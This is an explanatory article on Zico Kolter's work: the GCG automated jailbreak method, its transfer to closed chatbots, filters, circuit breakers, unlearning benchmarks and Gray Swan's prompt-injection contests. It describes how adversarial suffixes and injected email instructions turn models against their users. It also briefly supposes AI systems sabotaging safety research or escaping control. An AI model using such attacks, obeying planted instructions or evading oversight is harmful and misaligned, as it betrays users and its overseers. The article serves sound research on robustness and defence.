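# Zico Kolter on adversarial robustness of language models and AI safety oversight at OpenAI

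## Who is Zico Kolter, and how did his group break the safeguards of language models?

J. Zico Kolter is a computer scientist who heads the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University. He co-founded Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, and is its chief technical adviser. He joined the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in August 2024 and chairs its Safety and Security Committee. Datadog's *Zico Kolter*, a conference biography, lists these posts and another as chief expert at the engineering company Bosch.

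In July 2023 Kolter and five co-authors published an automatic way to make chatbots answer requests that their developers had trained them to refuse. One co-author, Matt Fredrikson, is now chief executive of Gray Swan. He said in Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos* in 2026 that the company grew out of his and Kolter's research at Carnegie Mellon.

### Tokens, safety training and jailbreaks

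A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software produces everything a chatbot writes by repeatedly picking one token, adding it to the end of the sequence and running the model again.

Kolter (2023) explained in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a talk from that December, that developers build a chatbot in two steps. They first train the model to predict the next token on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, including some things they would rather the model did not repeat. Then they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples that show it how to follow instructions. Some of these examples are refusals, such as an apology in response to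 a request for bomb-making instructions, and training on them is called safety training. From a limited number of refusals, the model generalises to harmful requests it has never seen. Kolter grants that this works very well in normal use, but he objects that developers have only "plastered over" the dangerous knowledge, which is still in the model.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training forbids. Before 2023, people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand, for instance by setting up a fictional scene in which the forbidden answer seemed to belong. Jailbreaks test a model's adversarial robustness, which is how well it keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses its input to make it fail. This is a much stricter standard than ordinary reliability. A model that refuses 999 out of 1,000 harmful requests might still have very little robustness, because an attacker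 needs only one phrasing that works and can then reuse it.

### Proofs for images, and why text is different

Kolter had worked on robustness for years before chatbots became popular. He finished his doctorate at Stanford in 2010 and spent two years at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before moving to Carnegie Mellon. He has also been chief data scientist at the software company C3.ai. When OpenAI (2024) announced his appointment to its board, it credited him with the first methods for building deep learning models with guaranteed robustness.

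Those guarantees were for image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. An attacker can make a classifier name a different object by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers kept proposing defences that others then broke. In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) tried to end this cycle with a proof. They computed a region large enough to contain every final-layer output that any small change to the picture could produce. If the classifier gives the same answer throughout that region, no small change can fool it. The region is larger than it needs to be, so the method also flags some harmless pictures.

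Proofs of this kind did not scale to large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found a way round that treats the network as a black box. Their system makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise of strength σ to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. Suppose the winning class comes up with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class with probability at most $p_B$. Then no change to the picture smaller than

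$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.99 and $p_B$ = 0.01, R comes to about 1.16. For scale, a change of size 1.0 could push one pixel across its whole range of brightness, or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method certified correct answers for 49% of pictures against changes smaller than 0.5. The figure fell to 12% at size 3.0. The noise costs accuracy too: the classifier behind the 49% figure got 67% of pictures right with no attacker present.

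Both proofs cover only small changes, which makes sense for pictures because the attacker wants a person not to notice. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that nobody inspects the text that goes into a chatbot, so the attacker can add as much as the model will accept. A guarantee against small changes therefore covers little of what a real attacker would try. The voting step is also awkward to apply to a chatbot, which can write anything rather than choosing from a fixed list of answers as a classifier does.

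### How the search works

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang, Kolter and colleagues added a 20-token suffix to the user's request without changing the request itself. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a suffix that makes the model comply.

Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that would make the model open its reply with a phrase of agreement that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is how to…". A model that has begun a reply this way tends to go on to give the harmful answer. They didn't target a complete answer because a request has many possible answers, and a suffix tuned to one of them would be of little use for other requests. If the target were only "Sure", without the repeated request, the search could succeed with a suffix that changes the subject and asks for a joke.

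Write $x_{1:n}$ for the tokens of the input, suffix included, and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ for the H tokens of the desired opening. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model opens its reply in the desired way. It falls from about 6.9 to about 0.7 as that probability rises from one in a thousand to one in two.

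To attack a model that takes images, an attacker can use the gradient of the loss, which shows how to change each pixel slightly to make the attack more effective. Many small changes add up to an attack. Tokens are discrete, so they can't be changed slightly. Some earlier methods optimised the continuous vectors that a model uses internally to represent tokens, then tried to convert the result back into text. Kolter explained that this tends to fail because the best vector almost never corresponds to a real token.

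GCG relies less heavily on the gradient. It temporarily treats the choice of token at each position as a continuous quantity, so the gradient gives an estimate, for every position and every token in the vocabulary, of how the loss would change if that token were put there. These estimates are poor because they extrapolate from a tiny change to a complete swap, but they are good enough to produce a shortlist of replacements.

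The suffix has 20 positions and the models the group attacked have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, which makes 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible single swaps. Running the model on all of them at each step would be far too slow. GCG keeps the 256 most promising tokens at each position, leaving 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps, and draws 512 of these at random. It runs the model on each of the 512 candidates, measures the true loss and keeps the best one, which is why the method is called "greedy". It then computes a new gradient from the changed suffix and repeats the process, for 500 rounds in total.

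The total is 256,000 test runs per model. Jain and colleagues counted 513,000 evaluations for an attack on two models at once, which they estimated is five to six orders of magnitude more than attacks on image classifiers need. The search still tests only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^90 possible suffixes, so its success suggests that working suffixes are fairly common.

Zou and colleagues said themselves that little of this was new. AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, also uses gradients to shortlist swaps, but it tests them at one position at a time, while GCG draws candidates from all positions. With the same number of test runs, AutoPrompt got Meta's Llama 2 to produce an exact target string in 3% of cases, and GCG did so in 57%.

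The last part of the method makes a suffix reusable. Zou and colleagues added up the losses for 25 different requests and searched for one suffix that lowered the sum. They added each new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They also added up losses across several models. The result is a single string that a user can paste after many different requests, including ones not used in the search.

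### What the attack achieved in 2023

To measure how well its attacks worked, the group built AdvBench, a test set of 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful instructions for it to follow. An attack on an instruction counts as successful if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry it out. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed.

GCG usually worked on models whose inner workings the attacker can see. A single suffix made Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot built on Meta's Llama, comply with 98% of 100 instructions that the search had not used. For Llama 2, which had stronger safety training, the figure was 84%. Oddly, suffixes tuned to one instruction each worked less often on Llama 2, at 56%, than the single suffix tuned to 25 instructions.

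GCG drew attention because its suffixes transferred from open models to closed ones. The method needs gradients, which companies such as OpenAI do not give outsiders. So the group computed suffixes on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and pasted them into the closed chatbots. The table gives success rates in per cent over 388 instructions.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
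|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With the better of two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| With one Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| With any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

People usually quote the bottom row, which favors the attack because it counts a success if any of the four suffixes worked. For Google's PaLM 2, the group also generated eight answers per attempt and counted a success if any one of them complied. The rows for single suffixes are a better guide to what one pasted string could do in 2023, and their figures are still far above those in the first row.

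Anthropic's Claude 2 resisted almost all of the attacks, but Zou and colleagues offered two reasons why the comparison might overstate its robustness. Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it a partial copy of GPT-3.5, and attacks on image classifiers transfer better between a model and its copy. Claude's chat interface also seemed to filter the input before the model saw it. The group did get forbidden answers from Claude 2 when they added some handwritten wordplay before the suffix.

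On Gray Swan's website, Zou, Wang and colleagues later called GCG the first automated jailbreaking method for large language models. That is a bit strong, because AutoPrompt, an earlier automated method, had a 95% success rate on single instructions against Vicuna in their own experiments. Their 2023 paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, claims only the first reliable transfer of automatically generated, universal jailbreaks across many models, which fits its evidence better.

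The group sent preliminary results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing the full method and code. Zou and colleagues defended the release by arguing that the technique was simple, that similar ones were already in print and that any determined team would have found it. They judged the added harm to be small for the time being because handwritten jailbreaks were circulating widely. They expected the danger to grow as companies let models take actions on their own, and they wanted people to know about the weakness before that happened. On the paper's web page, they doubted whether developers could ever patch the weakness completely.

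The companies' response seems to have been slight. That December, Kolter said he did not think anyone had done more than block the exact string from a news article. He had also seen ChatGPT begin an answer, stop and withdraw it. He guessed, but could not confirm, that OpenAI had added a content check and later removed it because it got in the way of ordinary users. He was worried about models that read untrusted material as part of larger systems, and did not think a chatbot's tutorial on hot-wiring a car was a serious problem.

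### Filters

GCG suffixes look like gibberish, so an obvious defence is to block gibberish. Within weeks, Jain and colleagues tested a filter that rejected any prompt containing a stretch of text with perplexity above a threshold. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. The filter caught every GCG prompt on all five models they tested. It also rejected about one in eleven harmless prompts, which is too many for a commercial product, though a company could send flagged prompts to a further check instead of refusing them.

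Zou and colleagues had expected filters to fail, as they always had in computer vision, because attackers target the filter and the model together. Jain and colleagues tried this by adding low perplexity to the goal of the search, but GCG could not achieve both goals. By the time a fifth of the prompts got past the filter, the suffix worked no better than no suffix at all. So this approach did not defeat the filter as it had in vision, at least with the search methods of the time.

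About a month later, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced a better method in *AutoDAN*. It built the suffix from left to right, the way a language model writes, and chose each token both for its effect on the target and for how naturally it followed the previous ones. The resulting prompts had lower perplexity than typical harmless ones. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) measured a median perplexity of 29,885 for GCG suffixes and 23 for its own. When Google's engineers tried a perplexity filter on their Gemini models, it worked extremely well against unreadable attacks and poorly against readable ones (*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025).

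GCG suffixes are also fragile to random changes in the prompt. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes such changes to apply the idea of randomized smoothing to text, and the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024) reports that it reduces GCG's success rate to below 1%. The filter objection is therefore right about GCG as published, but it is a weak answer to automated attacks in general.

### The dispute over transfer

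The other objection concerns the result that made the paper famous. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, computed GCG suffixes on the same combinations of models and tried them on 13 open models. The suffixes worked on some models but had little effect on others, including Llama 2, Google's Gemma and Starling, and for one version of each of these the average effect was zero. Suffixes computed on the smaller Llama 2 did not work on the larger one, or vice versa. When the team computed three suffixes on both sizes together, two produced no harmful responses from either.

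Meade and colleagues reproduced the original paper's transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They argued that GCG can't be relied on to find transferable suffixes, not that such suffixes don't exist or that the original paper was wrong. In their results, resistance depended on the kind of safety training. Models that had learned from human or automated preferences between answers resisted the attack, while models that had only imitated good answers, such as Vicuna, were easily broken.

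Part of the gap probably comes from how the attacks were scored. Meade and colleagues used a separate model to judge whether an answer was harmful, and called the older method of looking for refusal phrases brittle. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) scored the same attacks both ways. On one small model, the success rate was 93.3% when scored by refusal phrases and 62.6% when scored by GPT-4o.

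Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, give perhaps the clearest picture of how suffixes transfer between models. They computed suffixes on five open models of about seven billion parameters and tried each suffix on the other four, placing it before or after the request. Between 52% and 73% of the attacks transferred from other models worked on Vicuna, compared with none on Llama 2 and at most 5% on Alibaba's Qwen. Suffixes do transfer, but their success depends heavily on the target model, and the 2023 experiments included some easy targets.

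Kolter's best guess in 2023 was that suffixes transfer between models because of the training data. All these models learn from much the same internet text, and they may pick up the same patterns that mean nothing to people but help with prediction. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, including Kolter, generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models and examined the models' internal states. They used the "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Pushing the state along this direction makes a model refuse, and pushing it the other way makes it comply.

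A suffix transferred best when it pushed the model's internal state strongly against the refusal direction, and requests that only weakly activated that direction were the easiest to jailbreak. How similar two requests were in meaning made little difference. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Suffixes from the more resistant Llama 3.2 also worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. These findings partly reconcile the two sides, because they show that transfer is a matter of degree and has causes researchers can measure.

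### GCG on newer models

Plain GCG is less effective against newer models. Tan and colleagues got it to work on only 4% of AdvBench requests against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and on 12% of harmful coding requests. They concluded that larger models are harder to attack. Kolter, however, told Latent Space in 2026 that models have traditionally not become safer just by getting bigger, and that developers have to train them to be safe. The study does not refute him, because its three models came from three companies and had different safety training. Its search also covered only 200 rounds of 100 candidates, less than a tenth of the original total.

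Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Attacker Moves Second* that gradient-based attacks on language models are slow, expensive and still unreliable, and that skilled human attackers routinely outperform them. They recommended attacks that work directly on readable text. Two of the paper's lead authors also co-wrote the GCG paper.

The search keeps improving, however. *Claudini* (2026) counts more than 30 descendants of GCG and describes an experiment in which AI coding agents invented more. One target was an open OpenAI model that screens messages for dangerous content. The best existing method got past it on 47.5% of 40 test requests about weapons of mass destruction, while the best agent-devised method succeeded on 80%. Against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to ignore planted instructions, the figures were 82% and 100%. The agents made most of this progress by recombining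 parts of older methods, and they did far worse when they started from GCG alone. All the targets were open models, so the results don't show how the closed models of 2026 would fare.

GCG has become a standard stress test. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (November 2026) still runs it for 500 rounds and scores the suffixes on AdvBench. But a defence can pass this test and still fail against a stronger attack. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025), standard GCG had a 0% success rate against a defended version of Llama 3. A variant that also used earlier stages of the model's defensive training found one suffix that worked on the first try 75.3% of the time.

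## Can models be made to resist attacks, or to forget what they have learned?

Kolter, Andy Zou and Matt Fredrikson helped develop circuit breakers about a year after GCG. This defence trains a model so that its internal states are disrupted when it begins to produce harmful output.

### Circuit breakers

Safety training mostly teaches a model to open with a refusal. If an attacker gets it past the opening, the model can still write the harmful answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to take away that ability. They reasoned that people can ask for bomb-making instructions in endless ways, but the internal states a model needs to write the instructions don't depend on how people ask, so a defence aimed at those states wouldn't have to anticipate the attack.

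An internal state is the list of numbers that a model computes for a token at one of its layers. The method needs two collections of text. The Circuit Breaker Set holds harmful answers. The team deleted the requests that went with them because a model with good safety training would refuse most harmful requests, which would produce the wrong internal states. The Retain Set holds ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound dangerous and, for Llama 3, examples of proper refusals.

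Training starts with two identical copies of the model. One stays frozen and the other changes. Write $h(x)$ for the internal state of the frozen copy on a text $x$, and $h'(x)$ for that of the changing copy. With $x_s$ from the Circuit Breaker Set and $x_r$ from the Retain Set, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max\bigl(0, \cos(h(x_s), h'(x_s))\bigr) + c_r \lVert h(x_r) - h'(x_r) \rVert$$

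The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes harmful states away from their old direction until they are at right angles to it, and the model can no longer use them to continue the harmful answer. The second term keeps the states for normal text where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with the two terms weighted equally.

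The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. One version of Mistral had instead been trained specifically against GCG.

| Attack | Mistral | Mistral trained against GCG | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
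| PAIR (a second model rewrites the request) | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Average of all ten settings | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

Training against GCG worked slightly better than circuit breakers against GCG and much worse against almost everything else, which is consistent with the team's reasoning. Circuit breakers reduced ability only slightly. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, Mistral fell from 7.60 to 7.53 with circuit breakers and to 6.00 with the training against GCG. With circuit breakers, Llama 3 refused 6.2% of a sample of real chatbot requests, up from 2.2%. Zou and colleagues found that protection was weaker for kinds of harm that were very different from the training examples, and they claimed protection only in single-turn conversations and against content that a model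 should never produce.

The low attack success rates did not hold up against stronger attacks. A month later Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached 100% by attacking the numbers that represent the input inside the model. The original paper had measured 9.6% on Llama 3 for this kind of attack. The attack requires access to the model's weights, and Schwinn acknowledged that the result might not carry over to realistic attacks. But in October 2025 Nasr and colleagues also reached 100% against circuit breakers on HarmBench, using ordinary text. They bypassed 12 defences in all, most of them more than 90% of the time. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so their figure is a poor guide to how often a casual user would succeed, but it does show that circuit breakers cannot be relied on to stop unforeseen attacks.

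Gray Swan seems to accept the general point. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, including Kolter as a senior author, wrote that the latest adaptive attacks "can easily bypass" defences whose reported attack success rate was zero.

A side experiment in the circuit breaker paper may have held up better than the main method. The team trained a small classifier to detect harmful internal states and stop the answer, instead of changing those states. Across five settings, this cut the average attack success rate on Llama 3 from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers, although the attackers did not know about the classifier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists classifiers on internal activations among the protections against cyber abuse it added for GPT-5.6.

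### Unlearning and the invented authors

Circuit breakers leave the dangerous knowledge in the model and try to block access to it. Unlearning aims to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. It could also help people who want a company to delete their personal details from a model.

The natural way to check whether a model has forgotten data is to train another model without that data and compare the two, but this is far too expensive for a large language model. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, made the comparison practical by using facts that no model could already know. The team, which included Kolter, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. The first invented authors were too alike, with most birthdays in the 1970s and book titles full of "echoes" and "shadows", so the team specified details such as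 birthplace, genre and parents' jobs in advance. They then trained two small models, Llama 2 and Phi-1.5, on the questions and answers.

The task is to make a model forget some of the authors and remember the rest. In the 1% version, the model must forget 2 authors, covered by 40 questions. Harder versions cover 10 and 20 authors. The resulting model is compared with a "retain model", which learned only about the authors to be remembered. If unlearning worked perfectly, the two models would be indistinguishable.

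To compare them, the team computed a "truth ratio" for each question $q$ about a forgotten author:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a reworded correct answer, such as that Carmen Montenegro mainly writes historical fiction, and the five $\hat a_i$ are wrong answers, such as that she writes romance. The exponents correct for answer length. A low ratio means the model still assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong ones, even if it no longer generates the correct answer. "Forget quality" is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the unlearned model's ratios with the retain model's. A value below 0.05 means the two sets of ratios differ significantly, so the unlearning has failed.

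"Model utility" measures what the model has retained. It is the harmonic mean of nine scores on real authors, general facts and the remaining invented authors, so it is low if any one score is near zero.

All four baseline methods failed. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the data to be forgotten. Two others do this while trying to preserve the model's other knowledge, and the fourth trains the model to say that it doesn't know. On the 1% task, no method got Llama 2's forget quality above 0.01, and ten rounds of training instead of five didn't get any of them to 0.05. A test on 40 questions can detect only large differences, so these results are worse than they sound. On the larger tasks, some models did reach high forget quality, but by then they were useless. One answered a question about an author's career with "running running running". The damage also spread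 to related knowledge. In one run, answers about the remaining invented authors suffered most, answers about real authors suffered less, and answers about general facts hardly changed.

Scores soon improved, and by June 2024 *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% task. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), also at Carnegie Mellon, doubted that such scores meant much. They put two TOFU questions in one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about a remembered one. A model trained to say it didn't know refused to answer either question. Another method, which uses a classifier to spot forbidden questions, let both through, and both were answered correctly.

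Thaker and colleagues then wrote a filter that refuses whenever a forgotten author's name appears. It blocked every question in the 1% and 5% tasks and 99.7% in the 10% task, without harming other answers. This test is a little unfair to TOFU, because a fixed refusal doesn't imitate a retain model and the truth ratio can't be computed for it, but it does expose a weakness in papers that only count right and wrong answers. The team found a related problem on a benchmark for dangerous knowledge. When they replaced one wrong option in harmless multiple-choice questions with "SARS-CoV-2", the unlearned model's accuracy fell by 28%, while the original model's generally rose. The unlearning method seems to have taught the model to answer badly when a keyword appears.

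Kolter's group responded by testing the measures themselves. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) put nine unlearning methods and 16 measures into one framework and released more than 450 models to test them on. The group checked whether each measure could separate 30 models that had learned the facts from 30 that had not. They also compressed unlearned models, or briefly retrained them on the forgotten data, to see whether the knowledge came back suspiciously fast. TOFU's truth ratio separated the two groups best, scoring 0.95 out of 1, but it scored only 0.43 on the retraining test. The best measure overall was extraction strength, which is based on how much of an answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest.

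Dorna and colleagues ranked SimNPO first of eight methods, but they warned that other ways of combining the scores gave very different rankings. One of the original TOFU baselines came last because it forgot too much. If a model is unusually bad at certain questions, people can tell that someone has tampered with it. TOFU remains the usual test despite its faults, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* called it the "de facto testbed" in December 2025.

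### Safety from the start

If removing knowledge is so hard, developers could try to control how a model learns it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues, again including Kolter, tried this on a 1.7-billion-parameter model in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They graded web text by how harmful it was and changed the training data in stages.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8 |
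| Only the safest text | 43.8 |
| Safest text and careful rewrites of riskier text | 33.6 |
| The same, plus refusals based on the most harmful text | 25.1 |
| The same, plus texts explaining why such things are wrong | 20.0 |
| Full method, with warning tags in harmful passages | 8.4 |

Surprisingly, the second row shows that simply removing harmful text made the model less safe, probably because the model never learned how to respond to such material. The warning tags also help after training, since software can drop possible continuations that are likely to lead to a tag.

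The team measured these figures after training the finished models a little more on harmless maths problems, which tends to weaken safety training. Before that step, all the models had complied with almost no harmful requests. The experiment therefore shows that safety learned early lasts better, which is useful to know for open models that anyone can retrain. The requests came from standard test sets, and a determined attacker who adapts to the model might do far better.

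*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that adding synthetic text during pretraining improved alignment and complemented later training, with little loss of general ability. OpenAI also lists "pre-training interventions" among the sources of improved alignment in Astra, its September 2026 model.

### Agents and hidden instructions

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. In an indirect prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or email, to turn the agent against its user. In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, a conversation with the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, Kolter said he couldn't let an AI answer his email because a sender might tell it to forget its instructions and forward university acceptance letters to a stranger. He called this the "single blocker" to widespread use of agents.

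Much of the public data on the problem comes from competitions that Gray Swan runs. Red teaming means attacking a system with its developer's consent to find its weaknesses, and the company pays volunteers to do it on a platform called the Arena. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which Gray Swan wrote with the UK AI Security Institute, describes a contest in March and April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated jobs. In one job, the attacker had to get a shopping assistant to buy a gun even though it had information that its user was 14.

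More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every kind of forbidden behaviour. Indirect injections worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks in the chat. The organisers then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and found that most agents broke their rules in nearly every job within 10 to 100 tries.

The next contest, which Dziemian and colleagues describe, took place in late 2025 and covered only indirect injection. It added the condition that the agent's final reply show no sign of the attack. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. An attacker has planted text in a marketing email instructing the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out. The user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

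In the second contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not directly comparable with those from the first contest, which divided successes by sessions rather than attempts and lacked the extra condition, so the lower numbers don't show that agents had become several times safer. The second contest also gave attackers more help than they would usually have, since they saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. But even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Successes against every model kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so the contestants were not running out of ideas.

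Gray Swan keeps repeating the contest because fixed tests go out of date quickly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five more rounds up to August 2026 and a new three-week bounty for attacks on agents as companies actually deploy them.

People fall for this sort of trick too. Fredrikson told Latent Space about a contest in which attackers could either phish a paid human worker or inject instructions into an AI agent doing the same browser task. Humans ranked only fourth. Skilled attackers fooled them 60% to 70% of the time, while only a handful of attacks succeeded against the best couple of models. Fredrikson didn't conclude that those agents were safer than people, because some leading models will still obey an email that says this is a simulation and asks them to forward all future messages, which he thought no human would do.

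### Shade and Cygnal

Gray Swan also has an automated attacker, Shade, which it trained on data from human red teamers. Kolter said ordinary frontier models are bad at this work because they refuse to attack other models. In June 2026 he told Latent Space that Shade was now "quite a bit better" than humans at breaking models. Fredrikson immediately qualified this, saying that Shade finds more breaks in a fixed time on a specific set of tasks, but that he didn't think it had reached a superhuman level.

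Eight months earlier, Nasr and colleagues published a comparison that used a different automated attacker. The software succeeded in 69% of cases, while a crowd of more than 500 people, taken together, succeeded in all of them. Software can be faster than any one person and still miss attacks that a large crowd finds.

Gray Swan's main defence product is Cygnal, a smaller model that checks what goes into an agent and what the agent is about to do. Kolter said in *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* that AI labs buy the company's testing, while other businesses are the market for its defences because each has its own rules about what its agents may do. He doesn't claim that Cygnal solves prompt injection. He told Latent Space that a provable fix is about as likely in the near future as bug-free software, and that the realistic aim is a better trade-off between usefulness and security.

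### Does size help?

The competitions partly support Kolter's view that models don't become robust just by getting bigger. In the first one, GPT-4.5, which is about ten times the size of GPT-4o, was not correspondingly harder to attack, and o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different robustness. The late 2025 contest found only a weak link between ability and robustness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and the easiest to attack. Kolter suspects that even this link is partly misleading, because more capable models also tend to get more safety training.

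The figures for Astra fit his view, but they can't settle the matter. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without counting any outside filters. The company credited new training techniques for robustness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is also significantly more robust to prompt injections. But Astra is also much more capable than Sol, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the training.

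Kolter's own experiments are better evidence that training matters, because they changed the training and kept the model's size the same. They don't show that size is irrelevant. Testing that would require giving models of several sizes the same safety training and attacking them equally hard.

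## What dangers does Kolter see in AI, and how have his views changed?

Kolter's research deals mostly with people who attack or misuse AI systems. He also sees a danger that AI systems will do serious harm of their own accord, but he told Shlegeris in *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* (February 2025) that he does little academic work on it.

### Three dangers in order

Kolter expected the first danger to be manipulation by outsiders, who use tricks such as prompt injection to turn someone's AI against them. He thought companies would work on this without outside pressure, because nobody would buy an agent that occasionally posted the company's private accounts online, even if it usually did its job.

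The next danger is users who do harm on purpose. A capable model could make them much more effective at building biological weapons or breaking into computers through flaws that nobody else knows about. Kolter said that most of the harms companies prepare for are of this kind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards the company requires for which dangerous capabilities. Companies probably face less commercial pressure to prevent these harms, since many of the victims would not be customers.

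The last danger is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer stop or correct them. Kolter distinguished this from ordinary mistakes, such as an agent sending the wrong file. He meant cases like recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems and nobody can restrain the process.

He expected the three dangers to develop "in exactly that order", but he wanted researchers to start on the later ones straight away because he thought they were so much bigger. He also thought that work on the first two would help with the third, because a system that follows directions better is easier to control. But he said this would not be enough, and that loss of control probably needed more research than it was getting.

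He was less sure of the remedies further down the list. He saw a clear route to making models more robust against manipulation, even though nobody yet knew how to fix prompt injection. On misuse, he noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had written similar safety frameworks. He took this as a sign that they had found real problems, though he allowed that some of the agreement might be groupthink. He thought companies were getting better at measuring these dangers but still had to work out how to prevent them. He also thought it would be a mistake to remove all biology from a model, because the knowledge that helps someone make a weapon also helps others make vaccines. The unlearning experiments he worked on suggest a practical difficulty too, because the methods damaged related knowledge that the model was supposed to keep.

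### Changing his mind about loss of control

Kolter was least certain about loss of control. He had long considered the danger "very hypothetical" and research on it speculative. By February 2025 he found the danger much more tangible and no longer thought the earlier research had been speculative. "Maybe I'm late to the game," he said. He didn't name any result or event that had persuaded him.

Kolter did not think anyone could say how much a given piece of research lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe. He called such estimates "all just vibes" and wanted researchers to start measuring the effect properly. Shlegeris replied that loss of control is unusually hard to study because the models might sabotage the research and people might have to get it right the first time. Shlegeris feared that AI would become obviously powerful and frightening while the evidence on loss of control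 stayed inconclusive, and he asked what would happen then.

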